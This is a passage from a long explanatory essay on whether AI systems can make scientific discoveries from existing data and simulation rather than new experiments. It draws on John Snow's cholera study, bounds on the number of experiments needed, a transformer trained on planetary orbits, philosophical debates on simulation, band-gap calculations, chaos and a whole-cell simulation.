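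In the best-known natural experiment, the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in 1854 among London households that bought water from two companies whose pipes ran down the same streets. No one had assigned households to a company for the study, but one company had recently moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and the other had not. Deaths per house were more than eight times as high among customers of the company that had not moved its intake.

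An AI system could search hospital and business records for such accidents far more thoroughly than people do, which is one of the better reasons to expect discoveries from existing data. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues are more cautious in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper. They would use old records to discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays to test them, but they consider experiments necessary for establishing causes. Snow's case suggests that this requirement is too strict as a general rule, though it does hold for a compound that nobody has ever taken.

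### How many experiments does it take?

Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 20,000 genes, roughly the number in a human cell, directly affect which others. If she can randomise only one gene per experiment, she may need 19,999 experiments. Randomising a gene means setting its activity by chance, so that nothing else in the cell controls it. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that if she can randomise as many genes at once as she likes, 15 experiments are enough. For N variables the general figures are N − 1 when she changes one at a time and

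⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

when there is no limit, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the worst case, when every gene is linked to every other, no plan can do better.

To see why so few experiments are enough, take two genes, X and Y. A biologist who randomises X and leaves Y alone can learn whether X affects Y, but not whether Y affects X, because randomising X cuts off every other influence on it. To learn whether Y affects X, the biologist needs either to randomise only Y or to leave both alone and check whether they are linked at all. Randomising both reveals nothing about a direct link between them.

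She can meet these conditions for every pair by giving each gene a different 15-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one gene and not the other. Fifteen digits give 32,768 numbers, more than she needs. She must leave out the number made only of ones, because its gene would be randomised in every experiment.

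Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for cases with a limit on how many variables an experiment can randomise. With a limit of k, below half of N, it takes (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments. For 20,000 genes this gives:

| Most genes randomised at once | Experiments that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,999 |
| 10 | 5,321 |
| 100 | 864 |
| 1,000 | 119 |
| No limit | 15 |

In the plan with 15 experiments, none depends on another's result, so a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all in a single round. Good design can therefore sharply reduce the number of rounds, as *Think Twice* predicts, but not to zero. In the worst case, observing undisturbed cells can't replace any of the 15, because observation never randomises one gene of a pair while leaving the other alone.

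Real cells don't meet all of the proof's assumptions. It assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the genes, that the sample isn't a biased selection, and that no gene affects itself through a loop of other genes, but gene networks are full of such loops. The proof also assumes perfect data, so it ignores how many cells each experiment would need. Biologists can suppress many genes at once, but as Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge, suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising it, and a cell with thousands of its genes set at random would probably die. They conjecture that even with hidden common causes, 2 log₂ N experiments would be enough, or about 29 for the 20,000 genes.

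Some departures from the ideal could make fewer experiments necessary. Biologists already know a good deal about which genes affect which, and most pairs probably have no direct link, so the real problem may be much easier than the worst case. But a real programme would also need extra rounds to follow up unexpected results. The figure of 15 is therefore better evidence of how far design can reduce the number of experiments in principle than of how many a laboratory would need.

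### Particle physics

Biologists can at least intervene on the genes they study, but particle physicists often can't produce what they want to study. Particle physics has an enormous amount of data, and *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* describes the field's bottleneck as managing complexity. This fits the collisions that the Large Hadron Collider already records, but physicists have very little data on what exists at energies beyond the collider's reach.

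An older case shows how several theories can fit the same measurements. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described a type of radioactive decay with a formula that contained one constant, G. Physicists later explained the decay by a heavy particle, the W, for which

G ∝ g² / M²,

where g is the strength of the particle's interactions and M is its mass. Doubling both leaves G unchanged. Decades of measurements at low energy therefore fixed the ratio of g to M quite precisely but revealed very little about either one separately. By the time a collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced the W in 1983, theorists had predicted roughly the right mass, about 86 times that of a proton. But they had needed new measurements from neutrino experiments to do it.

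The same ambiguity affects any undiscovered particle too heavy for today's colliders to produce. Shalyt and colleagues describe work in which a program starts from a low-energy theory and systematically searches for high-energy theories that would look the same at low energy. The program can find candidates that people have missed. Existing low-energy data can't distinguish between these candidates, because the program selected them for agreeing with those data.

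Physicists have other grounds for preferring a theory. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Einstein built general relativity from principles of symmetry, rather than by fitting a formula to Mercury's orbit, and looked for confirmation afterwards. An AI system might do the same, but physicists have also followed attractive principles to predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the four known forces and predicted that protons very occasionally decay. In the 1980s, physicists used detectors to monitor thousands of tonnes of water and did not find decays at the predicted rate, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory.

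The next test may need a new experimental facility. Tomašev and colleagues note that these take years to build and that AI systems would have to compete for time on them. If AI fails to produce a successor to today's theories, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the systems reason badly or lack the evidence. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws to distinguish the two explanations. If a system found those laws but made no comparable progress on the real world, that would suggest that the obstacle is untestable or very complicated theories.

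### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already run a similar test with a well-known law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

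Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. They trained it a little further on examples of the true forces and had it predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if it had been using something like Newton's law to predict the orbits, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one to fit the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and not on distance.

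Missing information about mass probably doesn't fully explain the network's failure. The simulation left out the small pull between planets, so a planet's mass left almost no trace in its path, and no network could have recovered the masses from such data. But in the formula test, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true forces from each system, so that within a system only the distance remained to be learned, and it still failed. It also failed after training on pairs of bodies with similar masses. As a check, they ran the same test on a simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and the formula search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

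The experiment shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has found the law behind the data. This matters to anyone who hopes to use a network trained on observational data to predict the effects of interventions. For one planet circling a star, a rule for continuing an ellipse and a law of force predict the same positions. They give different predictions once a spacecraft fires its engine, and the training data contained no such case.

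Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the network's failure largely to design choices. The experiment therefore does not show that AI can't discover physical laws, or that discovering this one would take new data. The original network had to treat each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with no built-in information about which labels were next to each other. They gave a similar type of network ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

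What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, its internal activity closely tracked the dimensions of the ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. With only the last two, its activity tracked the force almost perfectly. The 100-position version predicted better over long stretches, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the one without the force law.

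The newer result also has limits. Liu and colleagues found the force inside their network because they knew to look for it, and the network never produced an equation. They didn't repeat the test of adapting the network to new tasks, which the earlier network failed. They also limited their network to two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more than that.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, whose training data presumably described Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other 440 moments were poor. Newer models may well do better. This failure, at least, was not due to a missing experiment, since the law was in the models' training data and they were given the positions.

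## Can a simulation stand in for an experiment?

Vafa and colleagues trained their network on simulated planets. This didn't weaken their test, because physicists know the laws of planetary motion well. A simulated drug trial, by contrast, would convince hardly anyone. Philosophers of science have argued for more than twenty years about why a simulation is enough in some cases and not in others, and about whether experiments are better in general or only sometimes.

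The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argues in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) that a simulation can teach us something new even though, as sceptics often point out, it is "no better than the assumptions built into it". People can have correct assumptions without knowing what follows from them. Meteorologists, for example, know the equations for how air behaves at any one point, but need a computer to work out what they imply for tomorrow's weather. Similarly, someone who knows the number 8,051 still has to calculate to find its factors.

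Simon also argues that a simulation can work when nobody understands the parts of a system very well, because the answer may depend on only a few of their properties. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components. The theory depends only on the components' failure rate and how they are connected, so it could apply to nerve cells even though nobody understands them as thoroughly as engineers understand electrical relays. But von Neumann could assume a failure rate, while anyone applying the theory to a real brain would have to measure it and find out whether other properties of nerve cells matter.

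### What real material adds

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin reported on markets he ran in his classroom. Each student received a card stating the most they could pay as a buyer or the least they could accept as a seller, and the students then bargained in pairs. Standard theory predicts a single price, at which as many people want to buy as want to sell. The students made more sales than the theory predicted, at a lower average price.

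A small example shows where extra sales can come from. One buyer would pay up to 10 dollars and another up to 6, while one seller would accept no less than 8 dollars and another no less than 4. At a single price of 7 dollars, only the 10-dollar buyer and the 4-dollar seller trade. But if the 10-dollar buyer meets the 8-dollar seller and the 6-dollar buyer meets the 4-dollar seller, both pairs can trade.

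In *Experiments versus models* (2005), the historian of economics Mary Morgan argues that an experiment can confound economists as well as surprise them, by giving a result that existing theory does not explain. A model can only surprise, because an economist can in principle trace its unexpected result back to what she put into it. Morgan's example is Chamberlin's classroom markets, which led him to doubt that markets even tend towards the predicted price. She adds that a classroom market is made of the same material as the economy, people making decisions, so its results support stronger conclusions about other markets than a mathematical model's do.

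Chamberlin's result only partly supports her. A program whose buyers and sellers bargained in pairs could also have produced the extra sales. But it could not have shown how hard real buyers bargain, which affects the average price, unless someone had already measured that.

The philosopher Francesco Guala offered another reason in 2002, which Sherrilyn Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, considers the most compelling argument for shared material. A programmer has to model how the system works, whereas an experimenter with a sample of it can act on the sample and record the result without knowing what happens inside. In the earlier example of the brain-disease drug, a volunteer would have fallen ill whether or not the modellers knew about the liver enzyme.

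### Good simulations and poor experiments

Experimenters, like people who run simulations, often study a stand-in for the thing they want to understand. In *A tale of two methods* (2009), Eric Winsberg imagines two physicists who want to understand the jets of gas that form near black holes. Both study how fluids interact at supersonic speeds, one by sending shock waves through a tank of fluid and the other by running a simulation. Neither can work on a jet directly, so each has to argue that the stand-in behaves like one. Which stand-in is better depends on factors such as how closely the conditions in the tank match those in space and which forces the program includes.

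Winsberg also doubts that shared material explains much. Engineers simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon chips, but nobody thinks this makes the results more reliable. The program would run equally well on chips made of gallium arsenide.

Wendy Parker, in *Does matter really matter?* (2009), also challenges the emphasis on material. According to Roush, one of Parker's examples is that a computer can forecast the weather better than a laboratory model made of real air and water, even though the model has more in common with the atmosphere. Parker also counts simulations as experiments, performed on the computer itself. Claus Beisbart disagrees in *Are computer simulations experiments?* (2018), arguing that an experimenter has to intervene on a system and then observe that same system. His definition is more useful here, since running a program doesn't intervene on the atmosphere.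 But whether a simulation counts as an experiment doesn't determine which method gives the better answer.

Emily Parke makes this point in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (2014), using a long-running experiment on bacteria as her example. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve. Three of the populations developed much higher mutation rates, and the researchers suggested that the same mechanism might operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. This is plausible because the bacteria are closely related.

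The group also used the flasks to interpret the fossil record. In one population, average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by over 25 per cent in the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300. The researchers suggested that rare useful mutations that spread quickly could explain similar jumps among fossils. This explanation depends on whether useful mutations were as rare and conditions as constant as in the flasks, and hardly at all on what the fossil organisms were made of.

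Parke argues that simulations can surprise researchers too, not just experiments. Her example is Avida, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. Its users wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that had improved. The population kept adapting because some programs had evolved to perform worse when given the test's inputs, so they were not deleted.

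Avida shows that simulations can surprise people, which Morgan doesn't deny. But the result followed from rules that people had written, and the researchers could explain it by inspecting the programs. By contrast, Parke's example of a surprise in an experiment is Barbara McClintock's discovery, while studying mottled maize, that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Geneticists believed that genes had fixed positions, so they would have had no reason to put moving genes into a simulation of maize. Parke herself accepts that studying a real organism is arguably a much better way to find hidden mechanisms at the molecular level.

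### Why the simulation is one step behind

Roush grants that a good simulation can beat the best experiment anyone can perform. But her claim is about an experimenter and a programmer who try to answer the same definite question about the real world. They have the same knowledge and equal skill, and each has whatever equipment or computing power the job requires.

Her main example is an experiment that helped reveal the structure of the atom. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms without their electrons, at thin metal foil and recorded where they landed. A few bounced almost straight back. Physicists knew the mass and charge of an alpha particle. They knew that atoms contain positive charge, but not exactly how much or how it was arranged. The leading model, J. J. Thomson's, spread the positive charge evenly through the whole atom.

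Suppose a physicist of the time had owned a modern computer and tried to simulate the experiment with gold foil. When an alpha particle of energy E grazes a ball of positive charge with radius R, it turns by an angle, in radians, of roughly

θ ≈ 2Zke² / (RE).

Here Z is the number of positive charges in the ball, e is the size of each, and k is the constant in the law of electrical force. If the positive charge fills the whole gold atom, R is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, and one atom turns a typical alpha particle by about 0.03 degrees. If the charge fills a ball ten thousand times smaller, the angle becomes too large for this approximation, and a particle that hits the ball head-on bounces straight back.

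The programmer therefore has to choose values for Z and R, and the choice largely determines the answer. She could run the program once for each theory of the atom, but this would only show what each theory predicts, which Thomson and Ernest Rutherford worked out on paper. Geiger and Marsden didn't have to choose values, because the atoms in the foil already had the right ones. In 1911, Rutherford used their results to argue that the atom's positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus.

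This is what Roush means when she writes that simulation is "always one step behind". To get the answer, the programmer needs to know something that the experimenter doesn't need to know. More computing power wouldn't help, because Roush already assumes that the programmer has as much as she can use. Greater intelligence might help, because a cleverer physicist could perhaps have inferred the nucleus from what others had measured by 1909, and would then have known enough to write the program. Roush's argument doesn't rule this out, because she assumes that both investigators have the same knowledge. How much someone could have inferred depends on the information in the existing data.

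### Gold, jade and tyres

Geiger and Marsden tested a few pieces of gold foil, but physicists drew conclusions about all gold. Morgan and Guala would justify this by pointing out that all gold is the same material. Roush thinks shared material is not enough, since a rubber ball and a rubber tyre behave differently. All gold atoms could have contained the same amount of positive charge but in different arrangements.

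The physicists needed good reason to believe that gold is a *natural kind*, a class whose members also share properties that nobody has discovered yet. Roush illustrates this with jade, a name for two minerals. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is a better guide to green jadeite's density.

Two things don't have to be made of the same material to belong to a relevant kind. A cube will not fit into a round tube whose inner width equals the cube's side, whether the cube is wood or plastic. Manufacturers also create useful kinds. Because a factory makes all tyres of one model alike, a road test of a few indicates how the others will grip, even if the tester doesn't know what is in the rubber.

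An experiment's subject and its target must be of the same kind, in the sense that they share the unknown property that determines the answer. This seriously limits medical experiments. Human livers respond differently to the same drug, so Roush suggests testing narrower groups, such as men aged 40 to 55 without hepatitis. If mice lack the enzyme that makes a drug poisonous to people, an experiment could correctly show that the drug is safe for mice but wrongly suggest that it is safe for patients.

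Experimenters can also disagree about whether a sample is the right kind. Galileo argued that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a stone dropped from a tower would do the same on a rotating Earth. As Winsberg points out, a critic could have doubted that a ship and a planet are alike in this respect.

Roush's claim doesn't cover simulations used to explore possibilities, suggest hypotheses, design devices or plan experiments, and she leaves cost and ethics out of the comparison. If no unknown factor affects the answer, she considers a simulation just as good as an experiment. Even then, an experiment can be worth doing, because scientists may know enough to simulate something correctly without being sure that they do.

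These limits make the claim easy to defend but less useful in practice, because scientists can't use it to predict whether an unknown factor matters for a particular question. They usually find out by comparing simulations with experiments on similar cases.

### The test of protein folding

Roush's second main example is protein folding. A molecular dynamics program calculates the forces between a protein's atoms, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats. This takes a great deal of computation, and nobody knows the exact forces in a whole protein surrounded by water. Researchers therefore propose approximate forces and check whether the simulated protein folds at the right speed and into the right shape. If it does, they have some reason to trust the intermediate shapes it passes through, which laboratories could not yet observe atom by atom. If an experiment could observe these shapes,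 researchers would not have to propose any forces, because the atoms of a real protein already exert the right ones.

A few years after Roush's article, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved the prediction of protein structures. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), King reports that the AlphaFold database now contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and that networks of this kind often predict accurately without an explicit theory. AlphaFold looks like a counterexample to Roush, because nobody gave it the exact forces and no laboratory had to measure most of those proteins first.

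But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 laboratory-measured structures, all produced by the real forces, and does not simulate folding. Its developers could in effect treat the forces as a black box because experimenters had already done so. They could not have done this for alpha particles in 1909, when nobody had measurements from which a network could learn how the particles bounce. AlphaFold also addresses a narrower question than Roush's, since it predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein reaches it.

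Her argument still holds, but it is less of an obstacle to AI than it first appears. An unknown factor may require some experiments without requiring one for every new case. If past experiments cover enough similar proteins, a network can predict the next one without a new experiment. This supports the view in *Think Twice* that better use of existing results can make many experiments unnecessary, at least in fields with plenty of measurements.

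### Where simulation replaces experiments

A simulation can fully replace an experiment when scientists already know everything that noticeably affects the result. In Parke's example, chemists can calculate how the angles between chemical bonds change if arsenic replaces phosphorus in the backbone of DNA, and she thinks they would learn nothing more from an experiment. Whether a living cell ever makes this replacement is a separate question. In 2010, researchers reported that a bacterium from a Californian lake did so, and it took new laboratory work on the bacterium to show they were wrong.

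A much less accurate simulation can still be useful for screening. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 compounds work, and the simulation passes 5 per cent of the useless ones and rejects two of the ten that work. The laboratory then has to test about 508 compounds instead of 10,000, and finds eight that work. Missing two is acceptable for a company that needs one good drug, but would not be for a regulator looking for poisons.

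Engineers also use simulations to rule out designs. If a simulated beam breaks under its load, the real one will break too unless something the engineers overlooked makes it stronger. They can usually discard the design without building it. They need to be more cautious about a beam that holds in the simulation, since a single overlooked weakness could break the real one.

Simulations can save whole rounds of experiments by helping researchers choose the most informative one. A physicist in 1909 could have simulated both Thomson's atom and an atom with a nucleus, even without knowing which was right. The results would have differed most clearly at large angles, so she would have known to place a detector on the same side of the foil as the source, where particles that bounce back would land.

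Simulation lets scientists study things they cannot manipulate, such as the formation of galaxies. Beisbart describes how a cosmologist might start with an almost uniform distribution of matter, simulate how it develops up to the present, and compare the outcome with the real universe. If they don't match, she changes her assumptions about the starting conditions and tries again.

A mismatch can also reveal a mistake outside the simulation. From the late 1960s, physicists compared models of the Sun with measurements of neutrinos, particles that escape from its core and pass through almost everything. The first detector caught only about a third of the number they expected. Physicists could not be sure whether the solar models or their understanding of neutrinos was wrong until 2001 and 2002, when measurements from a new kind of detector in Canada showed that neutrinos change type on their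 way to the Earth and that the models had predicted the total number quite well.

Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they simulate it with and without the greenhouse gases that people have added. They test the models against records of past temperatures, rainfall and ice. A model that leaves out a process important in the past will often fail this test, but a model could still pass without a process that begins only in a much warmer climate, because that process may have left no trace in the records.

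## Why can the known laws of physics not simply be computed?

When Geiger and Marsden fired alpha particles at gold, nobody knew how an atom's charge was arranged or could have written the right simulation. For most of chemistry, biology and materials science, physicists now know the underlying equations, which govern electrons and atomic nuclei at everyday energies, and an AI system can look them up. That does not mean it can calculate the result of almost any laboratory experiment without running it.

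Even when the laws governing a system are known, computing its behavior can fail for three reasons. The calculation may require too much computing power. The system may be so sensitive that a tiny error in the starting state ruins the forecast. Or the starting state may be unknown, such as which impurities a crystal contains. More computing power helps a great deal with the first problem but only a little with sensitivity, and it can't replace missing measurements of the starting state.

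### The cost of an exact answer

An electron in a crystal can have only certain energies. Semiconductors and insulators have a band gap, a range of energies that no electron can have. Its width largely determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. The gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) in silicon and about 5.5 eV in diamond.

In principle, the gap follows from one equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926:

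HΨ = EΨ.

H stands for the electrons' energy of motion and all the electrical forces on them, and E is the total energy. Ψ, the wavefunction, gives the probability of finding the electrons in any particular arrangement. Because every electron repels every other, nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. The wavefunction needs a separate number for each arrangement of all of them. If a physicist divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, N electrons require

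K³ᴺ numbers.

The repeating unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Storing their wavefunction on a grid with only 10 points along each of the three dimensions per electron would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The repeating unit of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, has 76 electrons and would need 10²²⁸ numbers. Many of these numbers are duplicates because electrons are interchangeable, but removing the duplicates would still leave far too many. On this grid, each additional electron requires a thousand times as much memory.

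Density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the properties of molecules and materials, replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on this density. Storing the density on the same coarse grid takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that this reformulation is exact, but that one part of it, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown. This functional is a rule that takes the density and returns the energy due to the electrons' more intricate quantum interactions. Physicists have proposed hundreds of approximations to it.

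The simplest approximation in common use in density functional theory (DFT), the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. A more accurate method called GW usually starts from a DFT calculation, then calculates how the surrounding electrons rearrange when one electron arrives or leaves, and how much this weakens the forces between electrons.

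The time for an LDA calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a conventional GW calculation with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer takes a minute to run LDA on 100 electrons, about right for a simple crystal with ten atoms in its repeating unit, and 100 minutes to run GW. Larger systems then take:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
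| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Real programs differ in their overheads, so how the computing time grows with the number of electrons matters more than the exact times. A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten times as many electrons with LDA in the same time, but only about five or six times as many with GW. Both gains are much better than one extra electron, but still leave the calculations a long way from a piece of material large enough to see.

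### How close the approximations come

LDA typically puts the band gap about 50 per cent too low. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, tested two of the best DFT functionals and several versions of GW against measured gaps. For 94 materials they had results from every method:

| Method | Average error (eV) |
|---|---|
| DFT with the mBJ functional | 0.58 |
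| DFT with the HSE06 functional | 0.82 |
| GW, simplest version | 0.46 |
| GW, one pass with a fuller treatment of the electrons' response | 0.31 |
| GW, repeated until the result stops changing | 0.60 |
| The same, with a further correction to the electrons' response | 0.30 |

An error of 0.3 eV would be more than a quarter of silicon's band gap. Nobody can yet reliably compute the band gap of an arbitrary new material to within 1 per cent, even though the underlying equation has been known for a century. Still, *Reliable Density Functional Theory Predictions of Bandgaps for Materials* (2025) notes that the GW method is often accurate enough to help researchers interpret a material's properties.

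The repeated version of GW is more rigorous than a single pass, but its average error is about twice that of the better single-pass version. A single pass benefits from two errors that happen to partly cancel. LDA makes the gap too small, which exaggerates how strongly the other electrons weaken the forces, while a standard simplification in GW understates the same effect. Repeating the calculation removes only one of these errors.

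Even the most accurate version owes some of its accuracy to luck. It gives a gap of 5.64 eV for diamond, close to the measured 5.5 eV, although it leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV. Another error of nearly the same size offsets this omission. A physicist who computes the gap of a material that nobody has made can't be sure that the errors will cancel.

Großmann and colleagues also had to limit their three more computationally demanding versions of GW to crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit, though the full set of materials includes crystals with up to 28. The most accurate version finished for only 101 of those 171 smaller crystals, mostly because the others needed too much memory or computing time. The whole project used several million processor hours.

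A disagreement between a calculation and a measurement doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Some disagreements turned out to come from the measurement. For beryllium selenide, a measurement with light had given a gap of 5.5 eV, while the calculation gave 3.98 eV. Großmann and colleagues argue that the measurement had detected a wider gap, the one an electron crosses without changing its momentum. A later X-ray study found about 3.8 eV for the true gap. But for copper chloride, where the measured gap is 3.4 eV, the most accurate version of their method gives 2.84 eV, and a simpler version comes closer.

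### Small errors that grow

Unlimited computing power would still leave some forecasts out of reach. In a chaotic system, two copies that start almost identically drift apart at an exponential rate. If the difference between them is δ at the start, after a time t it has grown to about δeλᵗ, where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. A forecast fails once the error reaches the largest size that anyone can tolerate, Δ. That happens at

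t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The length of the forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the starting measurement. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the forecast, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again.

How far better measurements extend a forecast depends on the system. Errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, roughly every five million years, so measuring the planets a thousand times better would extend the forecast by about 35 million years. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, the same improvement would add 20 days. The real gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster and spread to larger features. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit detailed forecasts to a few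 weeks at most, however good the measurements. For the path of a single molecule in a glass of water, a thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by well under a billionth of a second.

Chaos limits predictions of one particular course of events, such as which town a storm will hit next month. Averages over many molecules, storms or patients can be predictable even when no single case is, so predicting when water will boil doesn't require knowing any one molecule's path. Other quantities, such as the band gap of a crystal, aren't chaotic at all. Engineers also cope with chaos by taking new measurements as they go, as forecasters do to correct their weather models.

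The physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different limit in the 1980s, which applies even to someone who knows the starting state exactly. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where a single planet circling a star will be in a thousand years, without working out its position on any earlier day. Wolfram argues that for many other systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. His best-known example is rule 30, the cellular automaton on which the networks of Finzi and colleagues made no progress.

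His case rests largely on computer experiments rather than proof. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth value in the central column of rule 30 requires work that grows at least in proportion to n.

If Wolfram is right, greater intelligence can't always replace a long calculation with a short one. But a computer can run billions of simple steps a second, so it may still finish an irreducible calculation long before the process it describes ends. People also don't usually need every detail. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible automata become predictable when an observer follows blocks of cells instead of single ones. Irreducibility is therefore a weak reason to think that a laboratory must run the experiment.

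### Knowing what is in the sample

A perfect solver of Schrödinger's equation would compute the properties of the crystal described to it, but the crystal on the laboratory bench may differ from that description. If phosphorus replaces one in every million atoms of pure silicon, the silicon conducts electricity about a million times better at room temperature. A solver given only the description "silicon" could not determine whether the phosphorus is there.

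Großmann and colleagues found a harder case in copper sulfide. Their calculations give no band gap for a perfect crystal of one form of it, but the measured gap is 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Earlier work had shown that shifting the atoms slightly from their ideal positions opens a narrow gap. Real samples are badly disordered and don't contain exactly two copper atoms for each sulfur atom. A physicist would have to find out where the atoms in such a sample are before computing its gap.

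These cases require a measurement, but it need not be slow. A laboratory can often count the impurities in a piece of silicon within days, so this obstacle supports the information claim more than the time claim. The obstacle is much worse in biology, where the starting state involves thousands of kinds of molecule and changes from minute to minute.

### A whole cell in a computer

In 2026, a team led by the chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten simulated the complete life cycle of a living cell in three dimensions. They chose the simplest cell they could get, a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute had cut its genome to fewer than 500 genes, little more than it needs to grow and divide.

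According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), each simulated cell cycle took four to six days on two powerful graphics processors. The real cell completes its cycle in 105 minutes, so the simulation ran about 55 to 80 times slower. The team ran it 50 times, with a grant of 15,000 processor hours on a supercomputer.

Following every atom would have made the team's simulation far slower. A molecular dynamics program typically advances the atoms by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step, so a 105-minute cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Even at a thousand steps a second, which would be extremely fast for the billions of atoms in this cell, the run would last about 100 million years. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) built a starting model of this cell and were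 optimistic that such programs would soon show how all its parts move. The 2026 team simulated a full cycle by averaging over the motion of individual molecules.

They also relied on years of laboratory work. For an earlier model of the same cell, researchers took the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, which build proteins, from three-dimensional electron microscope images of frozen cells. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that experiments or gene annotations backed 98 per cent of the enzyme reactions in that model, but that the cell had 30 essential genes whose function nobody knew. Modellers also have to know how much of each substance the cell contains. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model that packs molecules into half-size copies of this cell and bases their contents on measurements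 of the cell's proteins and small molecules. For the 2026 simulation, two other laboratories measured how far the cell had copied its DNA and found that the cell divides symmetrically.

The simulated cycle lasted, on average, within two minutes of the real one. That is impressive for a model with so many parts, but it isn't an independent test, because the team repeatedly compared the simulation with experiments and refined it (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*). A stricter test would be to predict how the cell responds to a change that wasn't used to build the model, such as a new drug.

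The simulation is useful because it tracks everything in the cell at once, whereas no microscope can follow every molecule of a living cell through its whole cycle. A biologist who only wants to know how long the cell takes to divide can watch fifty of them do it in an afternoon, but Luthey-Schulten says the simulation can give "the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously". A typical human cell, however, has tens of thousands of times the volume of this one and about forty times as many genes, and researchers know its contents far less completely. Kelly's point that a simulation of every molecule in the body would run slower than the body seems likely to hold for now. Researchers don't yet know how much a modeller can leave out and still get the right answer about a human cell.

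### What better methods could change

The strongest counterargument is that AI may find much better approximations. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a neural network called Skala to serve as the unknown functional in DFT. They trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, mostly for small molecules. Nearly all of these came from very demanding calculations that stay closer to the exact equation, rather than from new experiments. Physicists know that equation, so computation can produce the training data, as it does in chess.

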